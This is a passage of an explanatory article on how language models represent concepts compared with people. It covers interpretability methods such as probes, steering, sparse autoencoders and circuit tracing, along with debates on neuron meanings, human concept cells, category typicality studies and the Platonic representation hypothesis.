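Somepalli and colleagues used the term "reconstructive memory" to describe cases where Stable Diffusion reproduced an object with the same meaning as the original but different pixels. People's memories of events are also reconstructions, as in the virtual-apartment experiment. Pham cites a 2007 paper by the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis for the view that recalling the past and imagining the future draw on shared memory systems. If so, people also make new scenes out of old ones, and recombination alone does not distinguish an image generator from an artist.

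Image generators and people may differ in the parts they combine. A patch five pixels wide has no meaning by itself, and a network that works only with such patches will sometimes draw trousers with three legs. Someone who imagines a toaster in a bathroom combines what they know about both, including what a toaster is for and where it usually stands. The features that Bradley found in SDXL are closer to this kind of knowledge than patches are, because they seem to separate qualities that apply to a whole picture. But Bradley measured only how those features depend on one another and on the prompt, and a model's features could be separate and still represent distinctions that no person would make.

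## What has been found inside language models, from 2022

Researchers can record every activation in an open language model and change any of them, which no one can do with a living brain. But the activations are unlabeled, so researchers need experiments to find out which distinctions a model makes and whether people would make them too. Much of this research, known as interpretability, dates from 2022 or later.

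### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe reads one fact from a model's activations, the numbers its neurons compute. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) explains the simplest kind with a model that has only three neurons. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and averages the activations, which come to (0.8, 0, 0.35). These averages define a direction in the space of activations. To score a new text, the probe multiplies each of the text's activations by the matching average and adds the products. A text with activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.70 and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so the first is more likely to be about cats. In practice, researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples and test it on others.

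A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. For example, if a model's answer depends only on the first of two activations, and the second is high exactly when the text is in French, a probe can detect French perfectly, yet changing the second activation would never change the answer. A complicated probe may also compute a fact that the model itself never computed.

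*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a survey, separates such observation from methods that change the activations. Ablation removes something, such as a neuron or a direction, and checks what the model can no longer do. To remove a direction *u* of length 1 from the activations *a*, the researcher computes

new *a* = *a* − (*a*·*u*)*u*

where *a*·*u* is the score that a probe with direction *u* would give. Steering adds a direction *v* instead:

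new *a* = *a* + *cv*

Here *c* sets the strength, and *v* is often the average difference between activations on texts that have some quality and texts that lack it. If adding the direction for French makes the model write French, later layers must be responding to that direction. On O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares this with studying a mouse, where researchers form an idea of what a part does, turn it off, and see whether the behaviour stops. Either method can mislead, because other parts may take over the work of an ablated one, and strong steering can push a model into states that never occur in normal use.

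### A game board and a map

In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs they trap. The transcripts listed only moves, such as "E3", without the rules or the state of the board. After 20 million games of random legal moves, the model proposed an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries.

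The researchers trained a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. The probes were wrong about 2% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on a network with random weights. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe for one square gave a different colour, and checked which moves the model now predicted as legal. The edited model made about 0.1 errors per position in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, and the unedited model made about 2.7. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so the predictions could not have come from memory of similar games.

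Simple linear probes, like the one for cats, had done badly at reading the board from inside the model. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others found that these probes worked very well when trained to detect "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of black and white, because the model represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong categories, even though the information is there.

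In the same year Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the probes accounted for about 90% of the variation in location among places around the world. Other probes recovered when historical figures had lived. When a whole region was left out of a probe's training, the probe predicted locations there less accurately but often kept the places in roughly the right arrangement, so the probe itself had learned some of the map. The evidence is also weaker than the Othello result because it came mostly from decoding, and a model can hold the location of Lyon without using it to answer a question about Lyon.

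### Three features in two dimensions

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. To avoid guessing in advance what a model represents, researchers first examined single neurons, but many of these responded to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found clean examples of such neurons, called polysemantic, and of neurons that responded to only one thing.

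In 2022 Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic offered an explanation, which they called superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, and it can do so by letting the features' directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and two neurons. The network gives the features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The table shows the activations for some combinations of features, and the score that each feature's direction gives.

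| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks turn negative sums into zero. A network that does this recovers a feature at full strength when it occurs alone, at half strength when two occur together, and not at all when all three do. Superposition is therefore useful when features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 2% of texts with A also contain B or C. Neuron 1 responds positively to A and negatively to B and C, so it looks like a mixture to anyone who studies it alone.

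Neurons can respond to more than one feature without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, a model can represent two features in two neurons along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The features don't interfere because these directions are at right angles, but each neuron responds to both.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

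Sparse autoencoders look for the directions automatically. The autoencoder has many more units than the activations it studies. Each unit *i* has a direction *d*ᵢ and, for a given input, a strength *s*ᵢ that is zero or positive. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

|*a* − Σ *s*ᵢ*d*ᵢ|² + *λ* Σ *s*ᵢ

The first term measures how badly the weighted directions rebuild the activations *a*, and the second penalizes active units in proportion to their strength, with *λ* setting the size of the penalty. In the case above, the direction for B rebuilds (−0.5, 0.87) with a strength of 1. Directions along the two neurons would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. Over many examples, the penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder towards the three true directions. It also discourages descriptions that use more strength than they need. Equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out, so strengths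 of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2 rebuild A's activations perfectly, but they total 1.6 instead of 1.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic used an autoencoder to split the activity of 512 neurons in a small one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

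In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use, training autoencoders with up to 34 million features. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and also to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. About two-thirds of the 34 million features never became active, so the size of the autoencoder does not show how many concepts the model has.

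### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method for tracing how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. The method replaces the model's neurons with a trained substitute made of more interpretable features, then draws a graph of which features influence which on a given prompt.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found many of the same features for smallness and for oppositeness in all three languages, and separate features that put the answer into the right language. When they swapped the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave synonyms in each language. Ameisen mentions that models often settle on words several tokens ahead. In a rhyming couplet, "rabbit" was active as a possible ending before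 Claude wrote the second line, and when the researchers suppressed it, the line ended in "habit".

For 36 + 59, the graph contained two paths. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is probably because Claude learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the schoolbook method, but had to develop its own way of predicting totals.

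People also give confident but wrong accounts of their own reasoning. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly all the shoppers denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of why someone would choose that way, which is close to what Claude seems to have done. A person who adds on paper can describe the steps accurately because they carried them out one by one. A model that writes out its working has a similar record of steps, though it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

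The graph gives more direct evidence than Claude's own account, but it describes the substitute, which only approximates the original model. The researchers therefore checked important steps by changing features in the original. They reported that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Features that change and steering that fails

In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. With 131,000 features, only about 30% were shared between runs. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, takes this as a sign that much of the structure people recover falls short of human concepts, which stay stable from one encounter to the next. But the language model was identical in every run, so the variation came from the autoencoders. The result instead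 casts doubt on any claim that a particular list of features is the model's own. Shani also cites later work in which the features that recurred belonged to a fairly small set that mattered most to the model's behaviour.

Many features also looked vaguer on closer inspection. Astral Codex Ten reports that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any faintly religious or awe-inspiring text, and that using features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

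Steering has a similar problem. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied between questions, and earlier studies had found cases where it pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. It was more reliable when the examples used to build the steering direction all differed in a similar way. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The directions Braun built from seven types of prompt differed but worked about equally well, so successful steering does not show that a researcher has found the one direction the model uses.

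In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared pairs of small networks that each draw a single picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the pictures they liked and the program made small random changes to the networks behind them. The researchers trained the other network by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The results looked identical, but in a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, such changes mostly distorted the skull in meaningless ways. The researchers called the trained network's representation fractured, because it had split one regularity into unconnected pieces, and entangled, because it had mixed up things that should vary separately. They suggested that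 large models may have the same defect, which would make it harder for them to generalise and to keep learning.

The comparison shows that a network can produce correct output from a poor representation. This result does not easily extend to language models, because a network that draws one skull gains nothing from representing mouths in general, while a model that reads a hundred languages benefits greatly from sharing one feature for smallness. Claude's method of addition fits the hypothesis better, because it relied on many special-purpose features for numbers of a certain size or with certain last digits, where a person would use one procedure.

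### A second look at single neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace a model's computation through about as few of its own neurons as sparse autoencoder features. These neurons are in the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The instability of sparse autoencoders matters less if researchers can use neurons instead.

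Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, went further and argued that superposition was mostly a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the idea of superposition. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that round shapes lower its activation. Other neurons come to detect related things during training. One began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to both "pr" and random-looking web addresses, until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words with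 "pr".

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that GPT-4 could describe just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL well. Cammarata, who started that project, puts the share of readable neurons at 1.7% by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of neurons in a new random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so each neuron counts twice. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on how much weight to give weak activations.

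Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, since with enough ingenuity one can find something in common among almost any set of things. A better test is whether a description predicts what the neuron will do next. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, applied this test to Qwen3.6-35B. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, rarely looks like random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from its description. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could repair.

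Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's running activations, whereas most earlier work had studied what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B becomes active both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the token "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, most of them related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they steered models with single neurons about as well as with trained methods.

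Other results count against a one-to-one match between neurons and meanings. One version of the method in *NeuronScope* (2026) sorted the inputs of neurons in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B into about five meanings each. That number may partly depend on how meanings are divided, because a method that looks for separate meanings will tend to find them. Models can also use many neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested while the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nanda's other objection is that neurons with clear meanings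 can still do something unexpected in combination, so knowing what each neuron means does not fully explain the model.

### Cells for Jennifer Aniston

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brains since the 1960s, when Jerome Lettvin used the phrase "grandmother cell" for a neuron that responds to one familiar person. The best evidence comes from people with epilepsy who have electrodes in and around the hippocampus. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes a patient in whom one neuron fired for seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Such neurons, which researchers call concept cells, also responded to a person's written name and to the name spoken by a synthetic voice.

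The responses are stable across contexts. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* compared two stories about the same person or place, and 97% of the neurons that responded to it while people learned the stories did so in either story. During recall the figure was 100%. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units (single neurons or small groups that the electrodes could not separate) in 17 patients, and made up a story for each patient from 6 to 12 pictures. Of 339 units that responded to at least one picture, 314 responded to exactly one, and 86 of these also responded to the written name. The units already responded this way before the patients learned the story. They fired again in the seconds before a patient named the picture from memory, and were active together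 again during deep sleep, which fits the theory that the hippocampus replays memories. But the replay did not follow the order of the story.

These cells are less selective than their name suggests. The Aniston neuron did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt but did respond to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* recounts that a cell that fired for Oprah Winfrey also fired, more weakly, for Whoopi Goldberg. Arruda and Quian Quiroga write that a cell can start responding to a new picture within hours if researchers pair that picture with one that already makes the cell fire. A test with a dozen pictures cannot show what else would make a cell fire. Researchers recorded 356 hippocampal neurons while ten patients listened to podcast stories, and found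 that each word they analysed involved 37 neurons on average. One neuron responded both to a word for remembering and to a pronoun, TecnoAndroid's *Cervello come ChatGPT* reports. Most cortical neurons in mice also respond to several kinds of information, with more specialised ones in the sensory areas, according to UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile*.

Both brains and language models contain some units that respond to one thing in many forms, and many units that help represent many things. In both, whether a unit appears to represent one thing or many depends on whether researchers look at its strongest responses to a few chosen items or at everything it responds to. But a person can acquire a concept cell for someone they met that day, while a model's neurons get their meanings over a long training run.

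### When a feature is a concept

Shani uses the definition of a concept common in cognitive science. Concepts let people sort things into categories, apply what they know to new cases and communicate. They stay stable across encounters and individuals, form hierarchies and combine with one another. The Golden Gate Bridge feature meets part of this definition. It responds to the bridge in languages and images that have nothing in common on the surface, as the Aniston cell responds to a face and a name, and changing the feature changes what the model writes. Stability across individuals is a harder condition to meet, but two people can share the concept of Jennifer Aniston without having matching neurons, so models need not have matching neurons to share a concept either.

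A person who knows about the Gospel and the password tool has two concepts that share the name "John", but the "John" neuron represents only the name. If the model has a concept of the Gospel's author, it must lie in the combination of that neuron with others, such as those for scripture and authorship. Shani thinks current models have not met the part of the definition that requires such combinations to follow general rules, though much of the evidence cited for this comes from a 2023 study of older systems.

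The boundaries of a category matter too. A "God" feature that also responds to any awe-inspiring text is useful for predicting words, but it groups a cathedral with a waterfall, although most people would put them in different categories.

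## Whether models group things as people do, from 2022

People group things differently for different purposes. Someone listing places that inspire awe, for example, might group a cathedral with a waterfall. A comparison between people and a model therefore has to specify the purpose. In 2022 Gabriel Grand and others did this with word vectors, an older technique that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. They drew a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "large" and scored animal names by how far along it they fell. A line from "safe" to "dangerous" gave the same animals different scores.

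Suppose the first number in a vector measures size and the second measures danger, and that a cow is (4, 1), a wasp (1, 3) and a mouse (1, 1). The mouse is like the wasp in size and like the cow in danger, but the ordinary distance between vectors combines the two qualities. The scores Grand and others calculated agreed with people's ratings for many, but not all, combinations of category and quality. Text therefore records much of what people know about things, but a researcher who looks only at overall distances may miss it.

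### What people's categories are like

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash. Psychologists call this typicality. People also confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is. Categories can have vague boundaries too. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg collected ratings in which a dress was typical clothing and a sticking plaster was much less typical.

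Rosch also found that one level of a hierarchy of categories matters more than the others. The same object is a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, but people usually call it a chair. Chairs have a lot in common and differ clearly from tables, whereas kitchen chairs differ little from other chairs, and pieces of furniture have little in common. Rosch called this middle level basic, and it is the level learners chose when they took a new word for a Dalmatian to mean "dog".

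How similar two things seem also depends on the alternatives. In 1977 Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. More people chose Sweden than Hungary when the third country was Poland, but more chose Hungary than Sweden when it was Norway. Fixed distances from Austria to Sweden and Hungary cannot explain both results.

### Broad categories and weak typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) combined the classic ratings into a data set of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared this data set with the activations of more than 40 models, including open language models with up to 72 billion weights and older word vectors. They could not test models such as Claude and GPT-5, whose developers do not release activations.

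They first used a standard algorithm, k-means, to sort each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. The algorithm tries to place each vector close to its group's average. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layer. BERT, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Shani and colleagues conclude that models broadly share people's category boundaries. The agreement is above chance, but its size is uncertain because the main text gives an average of about 0.45 for the models' input layers, while an appendix table of input-layer scores on the separate sets of ratings contains no value above 0.3.

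They then tested typicality by measuring how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird". The table shows how well this closeness at the input layer correlated with people's typicality ratings.

| Model | 48 items (1973) | 552 items (1975) | 449 items (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (word vectors) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
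| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Word2Vec, from 2013, did better on typicality than the far larger models. This makes some sense, because Word2Vec's vector for a word encodes all the information the model learned about it, while Llama's input layer holds only starting values that later layers work on. But the layers that sorted items into categories best usually did even worse on typicality. Translating the items into four other languages did not help either.

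The third test combined two costs, in the spirit of the information bottleneck. For *N* items sorted into groups of sizes *n*, the measure was

*L* = log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log₂ *n* + spread

The first two terms give the number of bits needed to name an item's group. The spread is the average squared distance between an item and its group's average, so it measures how much meaning the grouping loses. A lower *L* means a more efficient grouping. Suppose a model places a robin at 0 on a line, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 4 and a seal at 5.

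| Grouping | Bits | Spread | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow, penguin / seal | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| Robin, sparrow / penguin, seal | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

People would choose the first grouping, but k-means finds the second. In the real data, too, the models' groups had a lower *L* than the human categories, whatever the number of groups. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour compression, while people keep categories that look inefficient but help them reason flexibly.

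The toy case suggests a simpler explanation. K-means searches for groups with a small spread in the model's own vector space, and the spread is measured in that same space. Human categories would look inefficient there even if they suited people's own mental space perfectly, so the result is weak evidence about what either people or models optimize for. Across 13 models, *L* also did not correlate significantly with scores on a broad test of knowledge.

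### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers can also ask a model to compare things, as they would a person. Du, Fu and colleagues did this with 1,854 everyday objects in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). In each trial, the participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Which two go together depends on the third, so a dog and a goldfish are paired when the third object is a lamp, but not when it is a cat.

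The objects form more than a billion possible triplets. An earlier study had collected choices on 4.7 million of them from 12,340 people. Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5 as names with short descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as pictures. They then searched for a set of dimensions that would explain each participant group's choices. Every object has a strength of zero or more on each dimension, and the similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their strengths. The probability that objects *i* and *j* go together is

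*p* = e^(similarity of *i* and *j*) / (the same quantity added up over all three pairs)

Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and redness, and a strawberry is (1.5, 1), a banana (1.5, 0) and a fire engine (0, 1). The similarity is 2.25 between the strawberry and the banana, 1 between the strawberry and the fire engine, and 0 between the banana and the fire engine. The fire engine is then the odd one out 72% of the time and the banana 21%. Without the redness dimension, these figures are 83% and 9%.

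Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, the number an earlier study had found for people. Most were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". For ChatGPT, 31 dimensions correlated with a human one at more than 0.4, and for Gemini, 42 did. With 1,854 objects, a correlation of 0.4 is far above chance, but it is a loose match, since one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Objects also clustered by category. Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average gave the right category 83% of the time for ChatGPT, 78% for Gemini and 87% for people.

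People and the models differed mostly in their dimensions for appearance. People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, while neither model had one for red or black. The models had narrower dimensions for kinds of thing, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. ChatGPT's choices also depended on fewer dimensions per object, 3 to 8 compared with 7 to 13 for people. ChatGPT saw no pictures, which probably explains part of this. Yet people judge similarity in much the same way from pictures and language, according to *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, so having only text descriptions need not be a great handicap.

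The study also gives a reason to doubt that vector distances show everything a model has learned. On 48 of the objects, similarities computed from the choices of Qwen2-VL 7B, which takes images, correlated with people's at 0.70, while those computed from its vector distances correlated at 0.42. For Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, the two correlations were nearly equal (0.51 and 0.49). Models may therefore have learned more about typicality than Shani and colleagues' distances show. Researchers could test this by asking models to rate how typical robins and penguins are as birds, as Rosch asked people.

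Image-recognition models, by contrast, are weak at judging broad categories. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick the odd one out of three pictures, at several levels of abstraction. When the pictures came from broadly different categories, the models matched the majority choice in 36% to 57% of cases, while people agreed with one another in about 62%. When the task was to spot a category boundary, the best models matched the majority more than 90% of the time. One model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they looked alike in texture, colour or background. Language models may do better with broad categories because they learn from text, which often includes the fact that lizards are animals, whereas photographs show what lizards look like.

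The researchers then trained a "teacher" model on human choices and used its judgements to fine-tune the others. Agreement on the broad categories rose to 66–69%, and lizards moved closer to other animals. In 32 of 40 tests, the fine-tuned models were also better at recognising a new category from a single example. This suggests that the human hierarchy is useful for learning and that the original models had not learned it.

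### Emotion, living things and slang

Models agree with people more on some qualities than on others. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 Mandarin speakers and five language models rate 766 nouns and verbs from spoken stories on ten dimensions, such as space, time, emotion and cause. The four newer models matched people significantly better than GPT-3.5 in how their ratings related the dimensions to one another, and this agreement tended to rise with estimated model size. On single dimensions, agreement rose significantly with size for all ten except emotion and animacy (how far a word concerns living things). The dimension most distinct from the others was animacy in the models' ratings and space in people's.

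The team also recorded the brain activity of one storyteller and 22 listeners, and used the ratings to help explain how the listeners' activity followed the storyteller's. Human and model ratings both helped, but their contributions differed most for animacy, emotion and social content. Xu and colleagues had found that models were weakest on the senses and movement, so Hong and colleagues' results add emotion and social content to the likely gaps. The trend with size is tentative because it comes from only five models, and their ranking by size relies partly on outside estimates.

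*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) had 211 students and several models rate sentences such as "This food is gas" (slang for very good food) on 40 questions. Models often matched people's average ratings but agreed less with them on which sentences were alike, especially for idioms and slang. Size had little effect, as three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion weights got similar results. That range is much narrower than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, so the two studies may not conflict.

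### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If models come to resemble people as they improve, they should also come to resemble one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that capable networks are converging on one representation, whatever their design or training data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. The hypothesis treats pictures and text as shadows of the world, and holds that networks trained on either recover the statistics of that world.

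To compare a language model with an image model, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to one model and the captions to the other, listed each item's nearest neighbours in both, and computed

score = average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common

Language models that predicted text better had higher scores with image models. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models closer to an image model also tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the highest score between a language model and an image model was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement. At that score, the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours, drawn from 1,024 pictures, shared 1.6 neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

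Their explanation has a mathematical core. Some networks learn to tell things that occur together from things that don't, and the best solution makes the similarity of *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

log [*P*(*a* and *b* together) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes and leads in 2%, they would appear together by chance in 0.2%. If they actually appear together in 1%, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is 1.6. A network trained on photographs and one trained on captions would learn the same value if every caption held the same information as its photograph. Real captions leave things out, so the argument holds only approximately. Consistent with this, the two kinds of model were more similar when the captions were more detailed. Huh and colleagues also found that colours were arranged similarly whether they calculated the arrangement from pictures or from text.

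Huh and colleagues give three reasons why scale should help. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. All three reasons concern systems that do many things, so the hypothesis does not cover a program that only predicts protein shapes.

### Agreement on neighbours, not on distances

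Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Many measures compare all the distances in one model with all those in another. These measures give even unrelated models a positive score, which grows with the number of activations per item. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so models with more layers are more likely to match well by chance. The same problem can affect comparisons between models and brains.

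To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times. They set a threshold that shuffled data would exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the score is below the threshold

Gröger and colleagues' correction turns a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 into 0.17. They tested 204 pairs of language and image models. The correction lowered the correlation between one common global measure and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Models therefore increasingly match in which things they place near each other, but there is little evidence that they match in how near. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian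 representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results to tests that use different criteria, some stricter than others. Two models can agree on which items are neighbours but disagree on the distances between them. This may be related to the findings on human categories, since a robin's neighbours are enough to group it with the other birds, but its typicality depends on its distance from the centre of the category.

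### Shared world or shared data

Models may also agree because they learn from data that people made. People decide what to photograph and what to write about a picture, and they design the networks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and may steer models towards human-like representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the agreement among language models to the shared statistics of language and the shared transformer design. On a global measure of similarity, training made the models less alike, from 0.86 with random weights to 0.61. Untrained networks given the same text probably preserve similarities already in it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise points out that a representation depends on the input as well as the model.

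Human choices could explain why a model given captions agrees with one given only pictures, even though the two share no input, because a person wrote each caption to fit its picture. Similarly, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that models arrange concepts much as Wikidata does. That could also reflect human choices, since people built Wikidata and wrote the models' training text.

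*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures do not show that models represent reality. One difficulty is what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state becomes active for dogs and also for patches of grass where dogs often sit, it may mean "dog" and be wrong about the grass, or it may mean "dog or grass" and be right in both cases. Two models with such a state could match perfectly, but the match would not show which meaning is right.

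The shared-data reply explains why models group things much as people do, without denying that they do. If it is right, the resemblance should weaken where human choices leave no trace in the data. The image models that placed lizards near fruit offer some support, because they had learned from a vast number of photographs and still lacked people's broad categories until the researchers added human judgements. Larger image models might yet find those categories without help, as Huh and colleagues would expect.

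## How models and people learn something new, from 2023

Even if models group things much as people do, they may have learned to do so very differently. The most obvious difference is that models need much more language. Some researchers therefore train models on about as many words as a child hears, to see how much their learning still differs from people's.

### Words heard and tokens read

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimated how much language people take in. A child who hears a great deal of speech gets about 1 million words a month, which adds up to 60 million by the age of five and 240 million by the age of 20. Reading two 100,000-word books a week adds about 10 million words a year, so Frank puts the total for a 20-year-old who reads this much at up to 400 million. A child who hears little speech gets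 about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five.

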